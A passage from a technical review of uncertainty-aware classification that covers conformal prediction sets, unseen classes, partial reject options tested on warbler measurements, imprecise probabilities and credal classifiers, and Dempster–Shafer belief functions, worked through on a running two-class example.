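At 5%, x = 2 also gets the empty set. Only 5% of a class's members lie more than 1.96 from its centre, and x = 2 is just beyond that limit for both classes. An empty set means that the input would be unusual for every known class, which can be true of a point midway between two known classes as well as of an input from an unknown class. No input gets {A, B} at this level, because the rule keeps A only up to x = 1.96 and B only from x = 2.04.

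### What the guarantee covers

If an input comes from a known class, the set contains that class with probability at least one minus the error level. This holds for any distribution, score and number of calibration cases. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

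To prove the guarantee, suppose the new input is a B, and rank it by unusualness together with the 999 calibration members of B. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. Its p-value is 0.01 or less only if it is among the ten most unusual, which happens at most 1% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the unusualness score is poor, though the sets will be larger.

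The argument assumes that the input is a B, so it doesn't apply to inputs from unknown classes. No set of known classes can contain the right answer for them, and nothing limits how often they get a confident {B}. If an unknown class has the same distribution of measurements as B, a rule that keeps B in the set for 99% of real Bs must also wrongly keep it for 99% of inputs from that class.

For known classes, the guarantee holds on average across inputs. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can guarantee coverage for every input without stronger assumptions or infinite data. The 1% of errors might therefore fall mostly on blurred photographs.

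Calibrating each class separately, as in the running example, at least keeps the errors from concentrating in one class. But it requires enough calibration cases from each class. With n cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a classifier using a 1% significance level can never rule out a class with fewer than 99 cases.

### Scores built on class probabilities

Most conformal classifiers use the softmax probability of a class to measure how well an input fits that class. In the running example, the prediction set at x = 12 is then {B}. The classifier assigns every calibration member of B a lower probability of B than it assigns x = 12, so the p-value for B is 1.

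This score can still produce empty sets, but for the wrong inputs. At 5%, it keeps A up to 1.64 and B from 2.36, so only inputs between these values get an empty set. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that, in general, the inputs most likely to get an empty set are those for which all classes are equally probable, even though their sets ought to contain every class.

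Their alternative is to estimate the density of each class separately and keep a class if the input's density under it is above a threshold. Each class's threshold is low enough to keep the required share of that class's members. In the running example, this gives the same sets as distance from the centre.

A standard collection of iris measurements from three species illustrates the difference. A support vector machine assigned nearly all of the space to one species, including large areas without any data, where the density sets were empty. Because each class has its own density and threshold, a builder can also add or remove a class without retraining the others.

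The disadvantage is larger sets. At 1% in the running example, the distance score assigns both classes to 7.2% of known cases, compared with 3.7% for the softmax score. On ImageNet, Hechtlinger and colleagues estimated a density for each of the 1,000 classes from 2,048 features. Choosing the class with the highest density was right for 72% of images. But at an error level where half of the sets contained the right class, the sets averaged 2.7 classes and a quarter were empty. Hechtlinger and colleagues acknowledge that thresholding each class separately discards the comparison between classes.

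### Comparing each class with unlabelled inputs

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, give an example in which two classes differ clearly on the first of ten measurements and have the same distribution on the other nine. Density sets contained both classes for a large share of inputs, although the first measurement alone was enough to classify most of them.

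Their own method, BCOPS, scores an input by its density under a class relative to its density among the unlabelled inputs that need classifying. For each class, it trains an ordinary classifier to separate that class's training examples from the unlabelled inputs, which avoids estimating either density directly. It then calibrates the classifier's output as before. The classifier can learn which measurements matter, and the coverage guarantee for each known class still holds.

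Suppose the unlabelled inputs in the running example are 45% A, 45% B and 10% unknown, with the unknown inputs spread evenly from −20 to 20. At a 1% error rate for each class, an ideal version of the method includes A for x from −3.38 to 2.34 and B for x from 1.66 to 7.38. It returns both classes for only 3.9% of known cases, almost as few as the softmax score, and still returns the empty set at x = 12.

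The advantage disappears if the unlabelled sample contains no unknown inputs. The relative density of B is then twice its softmax probability, so x = 12 gets {B} again. The method also can't help with x = 4.2, because the guarantee prevents it from dropping B where most real Bs are, even if the sample contains many look-alikes.

Wrong training labels are another possible weakness. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) studies their effect on BCOPS and measures how often outliers get an empty set.

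### Partial reject options for four species of warbler

Conformal prediction uses one error level for both doubt and novelty, which is why x = 2 lost both of its classes at 5%. Karlsson and Hössjer (2020), in *Identification of taxon through fuzzy classification*, use two thresholds instead. Their classifier keeps a class if

probability of the class ≥ ρ · highest probability of any class

and

prior probability of the class · p-value ≥ τ

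The first condition drops classes that are much less likely than the most likely class. The second drops classes whose members rarely look like the input, and if it drops every class, the set is empty. Returning a set with several but not all of the classes is a *partial reject option*, because the classifier rules out some classes and does not choose among the rest.

With ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, this rule returns {A, B} at x = 2, the empty set at x = 12 and {B} at x = 4.2. Raising τ to 0.01 moves the upper limit for B from 7.09 to 6.33, so the rule flags more inputs as unfamiliar, but it still returns both classes at x = 2.

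Karlsson and Hössjer applied the rule to four similar species of warbler. Their data covered 54,155 birds, mostly caught at Falsterbo in Sweden, with up to three wing measurements each. They fitted a normal distribution to each species, adjusting for age. They then estimated error rates on birds simulated from the fitted model, with all four species equally common.

| Rule | Correct species missing | More than one species | Empty set |
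|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable species only | 2.5% | never | never |
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.58% | 7.9% | never |
| ρ = 0.1, τ = 0.001 | 0.66% | 7.8% | 0.07% |

These figures are for juveniles, and those for adults were similar. Allowing sets removed about three quarters of the errors. Almost all sets with more than one species had exactly two, so they still excluded half of the candidates.

The safeguard against unfamiliar birds worsened the results very little, but the simulated birds all belonged to the four known species. How many birds of a fifth species it would catch depends on how much their wings differ from those of these four. Unlike conformal coverage, the error rates also rely on the fitted normal distributions.

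The second condition uses a separate p-value for each species, so the classifier can drop a species that fits badly while keeping another that fits well. In *Identification of taxon through classification with partial reject options*, a later version of the paper, Karlsson and Hössjer contrast this with an older method that computes a single p-value for all classes combined.

*Classification Under Partial Reject Options* (2022) derives such rules from rewards. The classifier gets a reward of 1 if the set contains the correct class and loses c for every class beyond the first. The best set then contains the most probable class and any other with a probability of at least c. If the penalty also applies to the first class, the best set contains only classes with a probability of at least c. With unlimited training data, this second rule is the same as conformal prediction with class probability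 as the score. Chow's rule is another special case, in which sets of intermediate size get no reward.

The penalty for an error can also differ between groups of classes, so that confusing two common breeders is penalized less than confusing a common breeder with a rare visitor. Karlsson and Hössjer tested this on 882 juvenile warblers, and the results depended heavily on the prior probabilities. When they gave rare species extra weight in the evaluation, the classifier failed to name exactly the right species for 4% of birds when the priors were equal and for 50% when the priors came from the observatory's historical counts.

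Calibrating each species separately would avoid priors, but the larger collection included only 31 paddyfield warblers. Even if all 31 were used for calibration, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/32, or about 3%. At an error level of 1%, every bird's set would therefore include "paddyfield warbler", whatever its measurements.

### The error rate of single answers

Some systems can act only on a single class, so they have to treat every other set as a rejection. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the error rate of the remaining answers for two classes. An empty set is always an error and a set with both classes never is, so

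error level = share of empty sets + share of single answers · their error rate

which gives

error rate of single answers = (error level − share of empty sets) / share of single answers

In the running example at 1%, 0.5% of known cases get an empty set and 92.3% get a single answer, so the error rate among single answers is 0.005/0.923, or 0.54%. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 had nearly the same error rate, 0.58%, and withheld 6.8% of answers, compared with 7.7% for the sets.

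A builder can estimate this rate without labels by counting the empty and single sets. The formula is exact if the method is given the true class after each case and breaks ties at random. With a fixed calibration set, the formula needs a correction, which is small when that set is large. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues provide this correction.

Not every reject rate is possible. One experiment on a chemical dataset used distance to the nearest example of the same class as the score, with only 100 training examples. At most about 40% of cases got a single answer at any error level, so the system had to reject at least about 60%.

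They call an empty set a novelty rejection and a set with both classes an ambiguity rejection. These names suit a distance score at a low error level, but are misleading for x = 2 at 5% and for any score that gives empty sets only near the boundary.

A high count of empty sets also suggests that some inputs are unfamiliar, because known cases should produce empty sets no more often than the error level allows, apart from chance. If 5% of 1,000 inputs were as unfamiliar as x = 12, an error level of 1% would give about 55 empty sets, and the formula would return an impossible error rate of −5%. The count would not reveal look-alikes such as x = 4.2, because they get single answers.

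### A place in the set for unseen classes

Xie and colleagues address the missing classes directly. They first prove how much coverage a builder loses by using only the classes seen so far. At error level α, the probability that the set contains the correct class can fall to

1 − α − probability that the next case belongs to a new class

and can never exceed one minus the probability of a new class. In an example where half of new cases belong to new classes, coverage is at most 50%, although the nominal level is 90%. For the earlier sample with an estimated 1.2% of cases from unseen classes, an error level of 1% would give coverage between 97.8% and 98.8%.

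They solve this by adding a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every class not yet seen. The method tests the hypothesis that the new case belongs to an unseen class and includes the joker unless that hypothesis is rejected. The builder divides the permitted error between this test and the choice of known classes. The set then contains the correct class, or the joker if the class is new, with the guaranteed probability.

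A crude version of the test uses only the labels. If the next case belongs to a new class, it will be the only member of its class among all the cases. The earlier sample had 12 such cases in 1,000, and the new case would be the thirteenth in 1,001, so the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 1.3%. If the test is allowed to err 1% of the time, every set must include the joker, but at 2% none has to. Xie and colleagues also use the input's resemblance to earlier cases, so the joker can appear in some sets and not others. They call the results *conformal Good–Turing p-values* because they resemble the Good–Turing estimate.

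With a joker, the answer at x = 4.2 could be {B, joker}, which is very close to what the evidence supports, "B, or something that resembles B on this measurement". The joker also makes it possible to express total ignorance with the set {A, B, joker}, which excludes nothing. The empty set can't express this because it means "none of these", which would be false if x = 12 were a B measured with a broken instrument.

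But the guarantee requires old and new cases, including those from new classes, to be exchangeable. This is plausible in a random survey of insects, where some species are rare. Otherwise the guarantee fails for the same reasons as the Good–Turing estimate. For instance, if someone deliberately collects 500 examples each of A and B, the crude p-value is 1/1,001, so the test would almost always drop the joker.

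### Set size and the quality of training

A large set can result from poor training data even when the input is not ambiguous. Suppose such data had put the centre of B at 3 instead of 4. At an error level of 1%, calibration would have to accept any input within 3.33 of this wrong centre, from −0.33 to 6.33, to keep 99% of real Bs. As a result, 62% of the members of A would get {A, B}, compared with 7% with the centre at 4. Even x = 0, the most typical value for A, would get both classes.

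The guarantee holds in both cases, so coverage doesn't reveal the problem. A builder can look for it by retraining with more or better data. Sets that were large because of poor training should shrink, while the set for x = 2 should contain both classes at 1% however good the training is.

A set also doesn't show how probable each of its classes is. At 1%, x = 2 and x = 2.5 both get {A, B}, although the probability of B is 0.5 at x = 2 and 0.88 at x = 2.5. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe two numbers that a system can report with the set. *Credibility* is the highest p-value of any class, and *confidence* is one minus the second highest. Confidence is 0.999 at both x = 12 and x = 4.2, but credibility is 0.001 at x = 12 and 0.84 at x = 4.2.

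These numbers measure how well each class fits, not how probable it is. At x = 5, the p-value for B is only 0.32, because about a third of Bs lie at least that far from the centre, yet B is over 100,000 times as likely as A. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses in a set would want to know how much more likely one is than the other. That requires probabilities, or ranges of probability where the evidence is too weak for exact ones.

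## Reporting ranges of probability

A classifier that gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each may base this on a thousand cases or on none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with two coins. The first came up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The second has never been tossed and may be biased either way. Both get a probability of 0.5 for heads, but the second gets it only from the *principle of indifference*, which gives outcomes equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

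The encyclopedia traces the worry to Keynes, who wrote in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but adds to the *weight* of the argument either way. Joyce argued in 2005 that a single probability has trouble conveying weight because it mainly shows which way the evidence leans. Walley held in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) that, with little or no information, reasoning cannot reveal a most probable hypothesis. Norton claims that no probability is reasonable for some evidence, but he also doubts that sets of probabilities would help.

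Indifference also gives different probabilities when the classes are divided differently. With two classes, A and B, each gets 1/2. If a builder splits B into two subspecies, B as a whole gets 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about it. The probabilities also depend on how a quantity is measured. If a process takes between one and two hours, indifference between durations gives a probability of 1/2 that it takes less than an hour and a half, while indifference between speeds gives 2/3.

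### The reply from resilience

Precise Bayesians, who hold that one probability distribution is always enough, have a good reply. They say the coins differ in how far new evidence would move the probability, a property called *resilience*. Suppose we start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. One head raises the probability of heads for the untested coin from 0.5 to 0.67. For a coin that has already landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, another head raises it only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

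The encyclopedia objects that resilience can't justify a preference for known odds. In Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A Bayesian could give more weight to resilient probabilities, but would then be abandoning the usual rule of maximising expected value. The preference may not need justification, though, and some experiments have found it rarer than people usually assume.

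The Bayesian reply works well for a builder whose next step is to collect more data, because resilience determines how much another case is likely to change the estimate. It is less helpful when the system must act now and its owner wants protection against a bad estimate.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers similarly distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of that process. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a single distribution over the classes usually represents aleatoric uncertainty, while representing epistemic uncertainty requires some way to express uncertainty about that distribution.

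In the running example, the doubt at x = 2 is aleatoric if we know both bell curves exactly. If we had estimated the curves from ten examples, there would also be epistemic uncertainty about whether the probability at x = 2 is 0.5. A second measurement might reduce even the aleatoric doubt, so the boundary between the two kinds depends on what the classifier can measure.

One way to express this is a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. The range for a class runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it.

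### Ranges from counts

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley proposed the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, a way to calculate such ranges from counts. His standard problem is to predict the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown.

An ordinary Bayesian estimate behaves as if the builder had seen s imaginary cases before the real ones, with a share t of them in the class of interest. If n of N real cases belong to that class, its probability is

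(n + st) / (N + s)

The result depends on t, which the builder has no basis for choosing. Walley's model keeps s fixed and allows every t between 0 and 1, so the probability ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2 and half of the cases in the class, the ranges are as follows.

| Cases seen | In the class | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

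All three ranges are centred on 0.5, and their widths reflect how many cases have been observed. The ranges also don't depend on how the builder divides the other classes. Bernard (2006) uses the example of six marbles drawn from a bag, one of them red, in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. A Bayesian who initially treats all compositions of the bag as equally likely gives red a probability of 0.25 if the listed colours are "red" and "other", 0.22 if three colours are listed, and 0.125 if ten are. Walley's range is 0.125 to 0.375 in each case.

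The builder still has to choose s. If s is close to 0, a single B is enough to move the whole range for B close to 1. If s is very large, the range stays nearly as wide as 0 to 1, so the model learns almost nothing. Bernard describes these extremes as too precise and too imprecise, respectively.

A class that never occurs in 1,000 cases gets a range of 0 to 0.002 with s = 2, however many classes are on the list. The same range applies to all unseen classes together, yet in the earlier sample of 1,000 cases the Good–Turing estimate for them was 1.2%, six times Walley's upper limit. That estimate depends on the number of classes that occurred exactly once, which Walley's model does not use. His range would include 1.2% only if s were above 12. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found a related problem in estimating how often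 one cause disables several components at once. With s = 2, the model learned too fast from counts of zero. Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of possible classes.

### Credal classifiers

A *credal classifier* uses such ranges to decide which classes to return. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), cite the *naive credal classifier* of Zaffalon (2002) and Corani and Zaffalon (2008) as an example. It is based on naive Bayes, which estimates how common each class is and how often each feature occurs within it, then multiplies these estimates as if the features were independent. The credal version can replace each estimate with a range from Walley's model. Setting s to 0 turns it back into naive Bayes, as *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems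 with sets of probabilities* (2022) notes.

One class *dominates* another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. The classifier discards the dominated classes and returns the rest, as *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) describes. It therefore returns several classes when the most probable class depends on the choice of prior, a situation that *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) calls "prior-dependent".

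Suppose we apply Walley's model to the past cases that have exactly the same features as a new case. A then dominates B only when A's count exceeds B's by more than s. With s = 2, three As and one B are not enough, so the classifier returns {A, B}. With five As and one B, it returns A alone.

A credal classifier also returns A alone when given 300 As and 290 Bs, although that answer will be wrong about half the time. It returns a set when there is too little evidence to tell which class is more probable, and here there is plenty. By contrast, the prediction sets in the previous section contained both classes at x = 2 however good the training was. A builder who wants a credal classifier to withhold doubtful answers must therefore add a penalty for errors.

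A simpler test drops a class only if its whole range lies below the range of another class. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) explains that this test generally returns more classes. Suppose one distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4. The ranges of A and B overlap, so the simpler test keeps B, although A is more probable under both distributions. The two tests give the same result when there are only two classes.

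### What the ranges show in the running example

Suppose we know only that the centre of A lies within 0.3 of 0 and the centre of B within 0.3 of 4. The credal set then contains one classifier for each possible pair of centres. At x = 2, the probability of B ranges from 0.23, when the centres are at 0.3 and 4.3, to 0.77, when they are at −0.3 and 3.7. The answer includes both classes when x is between 1.7 and 2.3, where 3.4% of known cases fall.

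At x = 12, however, the probability of B is practically 1 under every pair of centres. B's lead over A before softmax varies from 34 to 46 across the classifiers, compared with −1.2 to 1.2 at x = 2, but even a lead of 34 gives a probability very close to 1. At x = 4.2, the probability of B ranges from 0.9994 to 0.99996.

These ranges show uncertainty about where the boundary lies, but not novelty, because every distribution in the set assigns all its probability to A and B. More generally, ranges cover only what the model treats as uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates this with marbles drawn from an urn. Someone who uses the draws to estimate the mix of colours may be uncertain about that mix, but assumes that they recognise the colours correctly and that the draws are independent.

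A builder can therefore get a different result by treating the unknown class as uncertain too. Suppose the centres are exact, at most 1.2% of inputs are unknown, and the density of unknown inputs at any point is between 0 and 0.8. The value 0.8 is the peak density of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, like the earlier class close to B. Applying Bayes' rule with the lowest and highest values gives the last column below.

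| Input | Range for B with uncertain centres | Range for B with a possible unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| x = 12 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| x = 4.2 | 0.9994 to 0.99996 | 0.95 to 0.9998 |

The range of 0 to 1 at x = 12 expresses total ignorance, since we can't tell from the evidence whether this is an extreme B or something new. At x = 4.2 the range is narrow only because we assumed that unknown inputs are rare. If they could be half of all inputs, the range would start at 0.20. The method still depends on assumptions about the unknown class, but it requires only limits on that class's share and density, whereas the joint rule requires exact values.

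### Deciding with a range

A range of expected losses may not determine which action is best. At x = 2, for example, the probability p of B ranges from 0.23 to 0.77. If a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, the expected loss is p for answering "A" and 1 − p for answering "B", so both range from 0.23 to 0.77. There are three common rules for choosing among "A", "B" and rejection.

Walley's *maximality* rule drops an option only if a single other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution. Levi's *E-admissibility* rule keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. The *worst-case rule* chooses the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published an influential defence of it in 1989.

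| Cost of a rejection | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps | Worst-case rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.3 | A, B, reject | A, B, reject | reject |
| 0.6 | A, B, reject | A, B | reject |
| 0.8 | A, B | A, B | A or B |

The rules differ most when rejection has a loss of 0.6. Neither answer beats rejection under every distribution, so maximality keeps all the options. E-admissibility rules out rejection because, under any single distribution, the better answer has an expected loss of at most 0.5. The worst-case rule selects rejection because 0.6 is less than 0.77, the worst-case expected loss from answering. If the system may choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the expected loss is 0.5 whatever p is. Maximality then also rules out rejection, and the worst-case rule selects the coin toss.

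The first two rules often leave several options, so an automatic system needs a further rule to choose one. The worst-case rule selects a single option unless there is a tie, but it is cautious. With a rejection cost of 0.1, it assigns a class only if the lower end of that class's probability range is at least 0.9. In the running example with uncertain centres, it rejects x between 1.15 and 2.85. This rejects 12% of known cases, compared with 6.8% under Chow's rule.

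The extra caution can be worthwhile. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car that could take a long safe route or a shortcut across three hazardous squares. The shortcut was better on average, but about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. One agent tried to avoid the worst outcomes but used a single estimate of the probability of a crash. When its data contained no crashes, it estimated that probability as zero and took the shortcut. The same method with a credal set never crashed, because a few safe crossings did not rule out a high probability of a crash. The map was deliberately simple, but the comparison isolates the effect of using a range.

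Sequences of decisions raise a further problem. Elga (2010) considers a coin of unknown bias and two bets offered one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Applied to each bet separately, the worst-case rule rejects both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga first argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could require accepting at least one of the bets, but later acknowledged in an erratum that one does. Others reply that refusing both may be permissible. Where possible, a builder can avoid the problem by evaluating linked decisions together.

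### Ranges from neural networks

Most credal methods for neural networks train several networks and record the lowest and highest softmax probability that any of them gives each class. Wang and colleagues object that most methods vary only the random starting point of training, so the ranges mainly measure how sensitive training is to that choice. Their method, CreDRO, trains each network on a different share of the hardest examples, from half of each batch to all of it, to simulate different changes in the data between training and use.

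Researchers commonly test such methods on novelty detection, which *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) calls a "commonly used proxy" for the quality of credal predictions. The usual score is the highest entropy among the distributions in the set minus the lowest. In the running example with uncertain centres, this score is 0.15 at x = 2 and practically 0 at x = 12, so it wrongly ranks x = 2 as more novel than x = 12.

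Löhr and colleagues compared seven methods with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. The unknown inputs came from CIFAR-100 and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Some of the AUROC values follow.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.859 | 0.911 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.867 | 0.892 |
| Credal wrapper (ordinary ensemble) | 0.918 | 0.971 |
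| CreDRO | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| CreWare | 0.931 | 0.980 |

CreDRO had almost the same results as the credal wrapper, which takes its ranges from networks that differ only in their random starting points. But Wang and colleagues report that CreDRO consistently outperformed earlier credal methods in their own experiments, so the benefit of its special training may depend on the set-up.

CreWare, which Löhr and colleagues developed, instead finds the training examples whose features are close to those of the new input, gives closer ones more weight, and adds up the evidence for each class. The less evidence nearby, the wider the ranges. This resembles Walley's model with N as the number of nearby examples. In the running example, CreWare would give a range of almost 0 to 1 at x = 12, where there are no examples nearby, and a narrow range at x = 4.2, where there are many.

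Löhr and colleagues gradually corrupted images of blood cells and found that CreWare's ranges widened as accuracy fell, while those of the other methods hardly changed. CreWare gets this advantage by measuring distance to the training data. The main comparison contains only credal methods, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary distance detector on the same features would do as well. Löhr and colleagues also acknowledge Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about labels differs from novelty, and do not claim to have resolved it.

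Other results suggest modest gains. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), a credal model trained on handwritten digits detected pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.996, against 0.994 for the better of two non-credal models. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) left whole classes out of training on networks of linked items. A credal method did best where linked items usually belong to different classes, but an ordinary ensemble was a few percentage points better where they usually share a class.

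How well a classifier detects novelty is weak evidence of whether its ranges contain the true probabilities. Coverage alone isn't a sufficient test either, because a range of 0 to 1 always contains the true probability. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) therefore proposes a measure that combines how close a prediction is to the correct class with how imprecise it is.

### When new information widens a range

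New information can widen a range of probability, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose A and B are equally common, and an engineer adds a sensor that always reads "high" for one class and "low" for the other, but nobody knows which reading goes with which class. If w is the probability that "high" means B, then the probability of B is w after a high reading and 1 − w after a low one. With no information about w, either reading widens the range for B from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval between 0 and 1.

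White (2010) used a similar puzzle about a painted coin to object to imprecise probabilities. The reading seems irrelevant to anyone who doesn't know the wiring, and if the range will be 0 to 1 after either reading, it seems odd that the range wasn't 0 to 1 already. Even a free reading can also leave the system worse off. Suppose a rejection has a loss of 0.6. Before the reading, the worst-case rule gives an answer, with an expected loss of 0.5. After the reading, either answer could have an expected loss of 1, so the rule rejects, with a loss of 0.6.

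Defenders reply that the reading is irrelevant only if w is exactly 0.5, and nothing in the evidence supports that value. The two readings also lead to different credal sets, even though both give the same range for B. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, argue that a much broader class of theories also allows people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence, so dilation isn't unique to imprecise probabilities.

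These replies make the wide range reasonable, but they don't remove its disadvantage under the worst-case rule. In this example, one labelled case would reveal the wiring and solve the problem. Dilation also shows that width is an unreliable measure of the amount of evidence. The range was a single point before the reading only because the classes were equally common. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range despite providing plenty of evidence.

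### Ranges that never narrow

A credal set that represents complete ignorance may also remain unchanged by evidence, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose some evidence is nine times as probable if the class is B as if it is A. Bayes' rule turns a prior range of 0.1 to 0.9 for B into 0.5 to 0.988, and a second piece of equally strong evidence turns it into 0.9 to 0.9986. But a prior range of 0 to 1 stays 0 to 1 after any amount of such evidence, because the set includes priors so close to 0 that they are still close to 0 after updating.

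Walley accepted this as a consequence of a trivial starting point and recommended priors close to complete ignorance. His own model begins with a range of 0 to 1 for the next case and still learns, because each distribution gives its prior opinion the weight of only s cases. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise probabilities. But *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma for those who want beliefs to reflect only evidence, since ways of escaping inertia appear to bring in something else. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a problem for anyone who includes every distribution compatible with the evidence.

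The problem can return when training labels contain errors. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proves that if an observer can mistake any class for any other, however rarely, Walley's ranges stay at 0 to 1 no matter how many cases there are. Under a prior that makes it almost certain that every case is an A, each recorded B can be explained as a mistake.

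One of their examples has 12 recorded cases of one class and 23 of another, with a 20% chance of misreading each case. In a plot covering every possible prior, the probability of the first class appears to reach only about 0.34, but it climbs to 1 when the prior share of that class is above 0.99999. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to the claim that the model needs no prior opinion. It is a smaller obstacle in practice, because a builder can limit the prior share to between 0.01 and 0.99, say, and the ranges will narrow again.

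Another solution is to remove distributions that explain the data badly. The encyclopedia mentions this as a proposal that needs more work, and credal methods based on *relative likelihood* do something similar. They keep a model only if it assigns the observed data a probability that is at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability any model assigns. A model under which hundreds of labels must be mistakes would soon be removed. The builder must choose the fraction, and as with s, no evidence determines the choice.

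Smith compares imprecise probabilities with belief functions, which can assign belief directly to a group of classes. Two of the tests used in the comparison are dilation and belief inertia.

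## Assigning belief to groups of classes

A *mass function* divides one unit of belief among groups of classes. A group's mass is the belief that the evidence justifies placing in the group as a whole but not dividing among its members. Ordinary probabilities are the special case in which only single classes have mass. Arthur Dempster introduced the idea in statistics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

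### Mass, belief and plausibility

Manchingal uses the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness reports seeing a man do it, but there is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk. The group {Peter, John} therefore gets a mass of 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to {Peter, John, Mary}, because a drunk witness's statement is not evidence for or against any suspect. A probability distribution would have to divide the 0.8 between Peter and John, although the testimony gives no reason to suspect one more than the other.

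Two further numbers summarise the evidence for any group:

belief = total mass of the group itself and of all smaller groups inside it

plausibility = total mass of all groups that share at least one member with it

Peter has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, Mary has 0 and 0.2, and {Peter, John} has 0.8 and 1. Belief and plausibility are lower and upper limits on a probability, so every mass function also defines a credal set.

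Total ignorance is a mass of 1 on the full list of classes. Each individual class then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Pure doubt between A and B is a mass of 0.5 on each, which gives each class a belief and a plausibility of 0.5. The photograph of a paw is a case of partial ignorance, with most of the mass on {cat, dog}. But the full list contains only known classes, so even total ignorance in this sense implies that the right answer is one of them.

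### Combining evidence with Dempster's rule

Suppose a second witness, who has a 60% chance of being reliable, says the murderer had fair hair, which fits John and Mary. *Dempster's rule* multiplies each mass from one witness by each mass from the other and assigns each product to the suspects that the two corresponding groups have in common.

| | Second witness: {John, Mary}, 0.6 | Second witness: anyone, 0.4 |
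|---|---|---|
| First witness: {Peter, John}, 0.8 | {John}, 0.48 | {Peter, John}, 0.32 |
| First witness: anyone, 0.2 | {John, Mary}, 0.12 | anyone, 0.08 |

The belief in John is now 0.48, although neither witness identified him. If two groups have no member in common, the product of their masses goes to the empty set. The total mass on the empty set is called the *conflict*. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining masses by one minus the conflict, so that they sum to one again.

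Combining total ignorance with any other mass function leaves that function unchanged, so a system that starts from total ignorance can still learn. This avoids the belief inertia of credal sets. For example, if evidence is nine times as probable under class B as under class A, one common way to convert it to a mass function gives B a mass of 8/9 and leaves 1/9 on {A, B}. A second, equally strong piece of evidence for B reduces the mass on {A, B} to 1/81 and raises the belief in B to 0.99. Other conversions exist, and the system's builder has to choose one.

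The rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If both witnesses were repeating what the same neighbour told them, the rule would count the neighbour's evidence twice.

### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, one doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. They agree only on meningitis, where the product of their masses is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by the 0.0001 that remains. This gives meningitis a mass of 1, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

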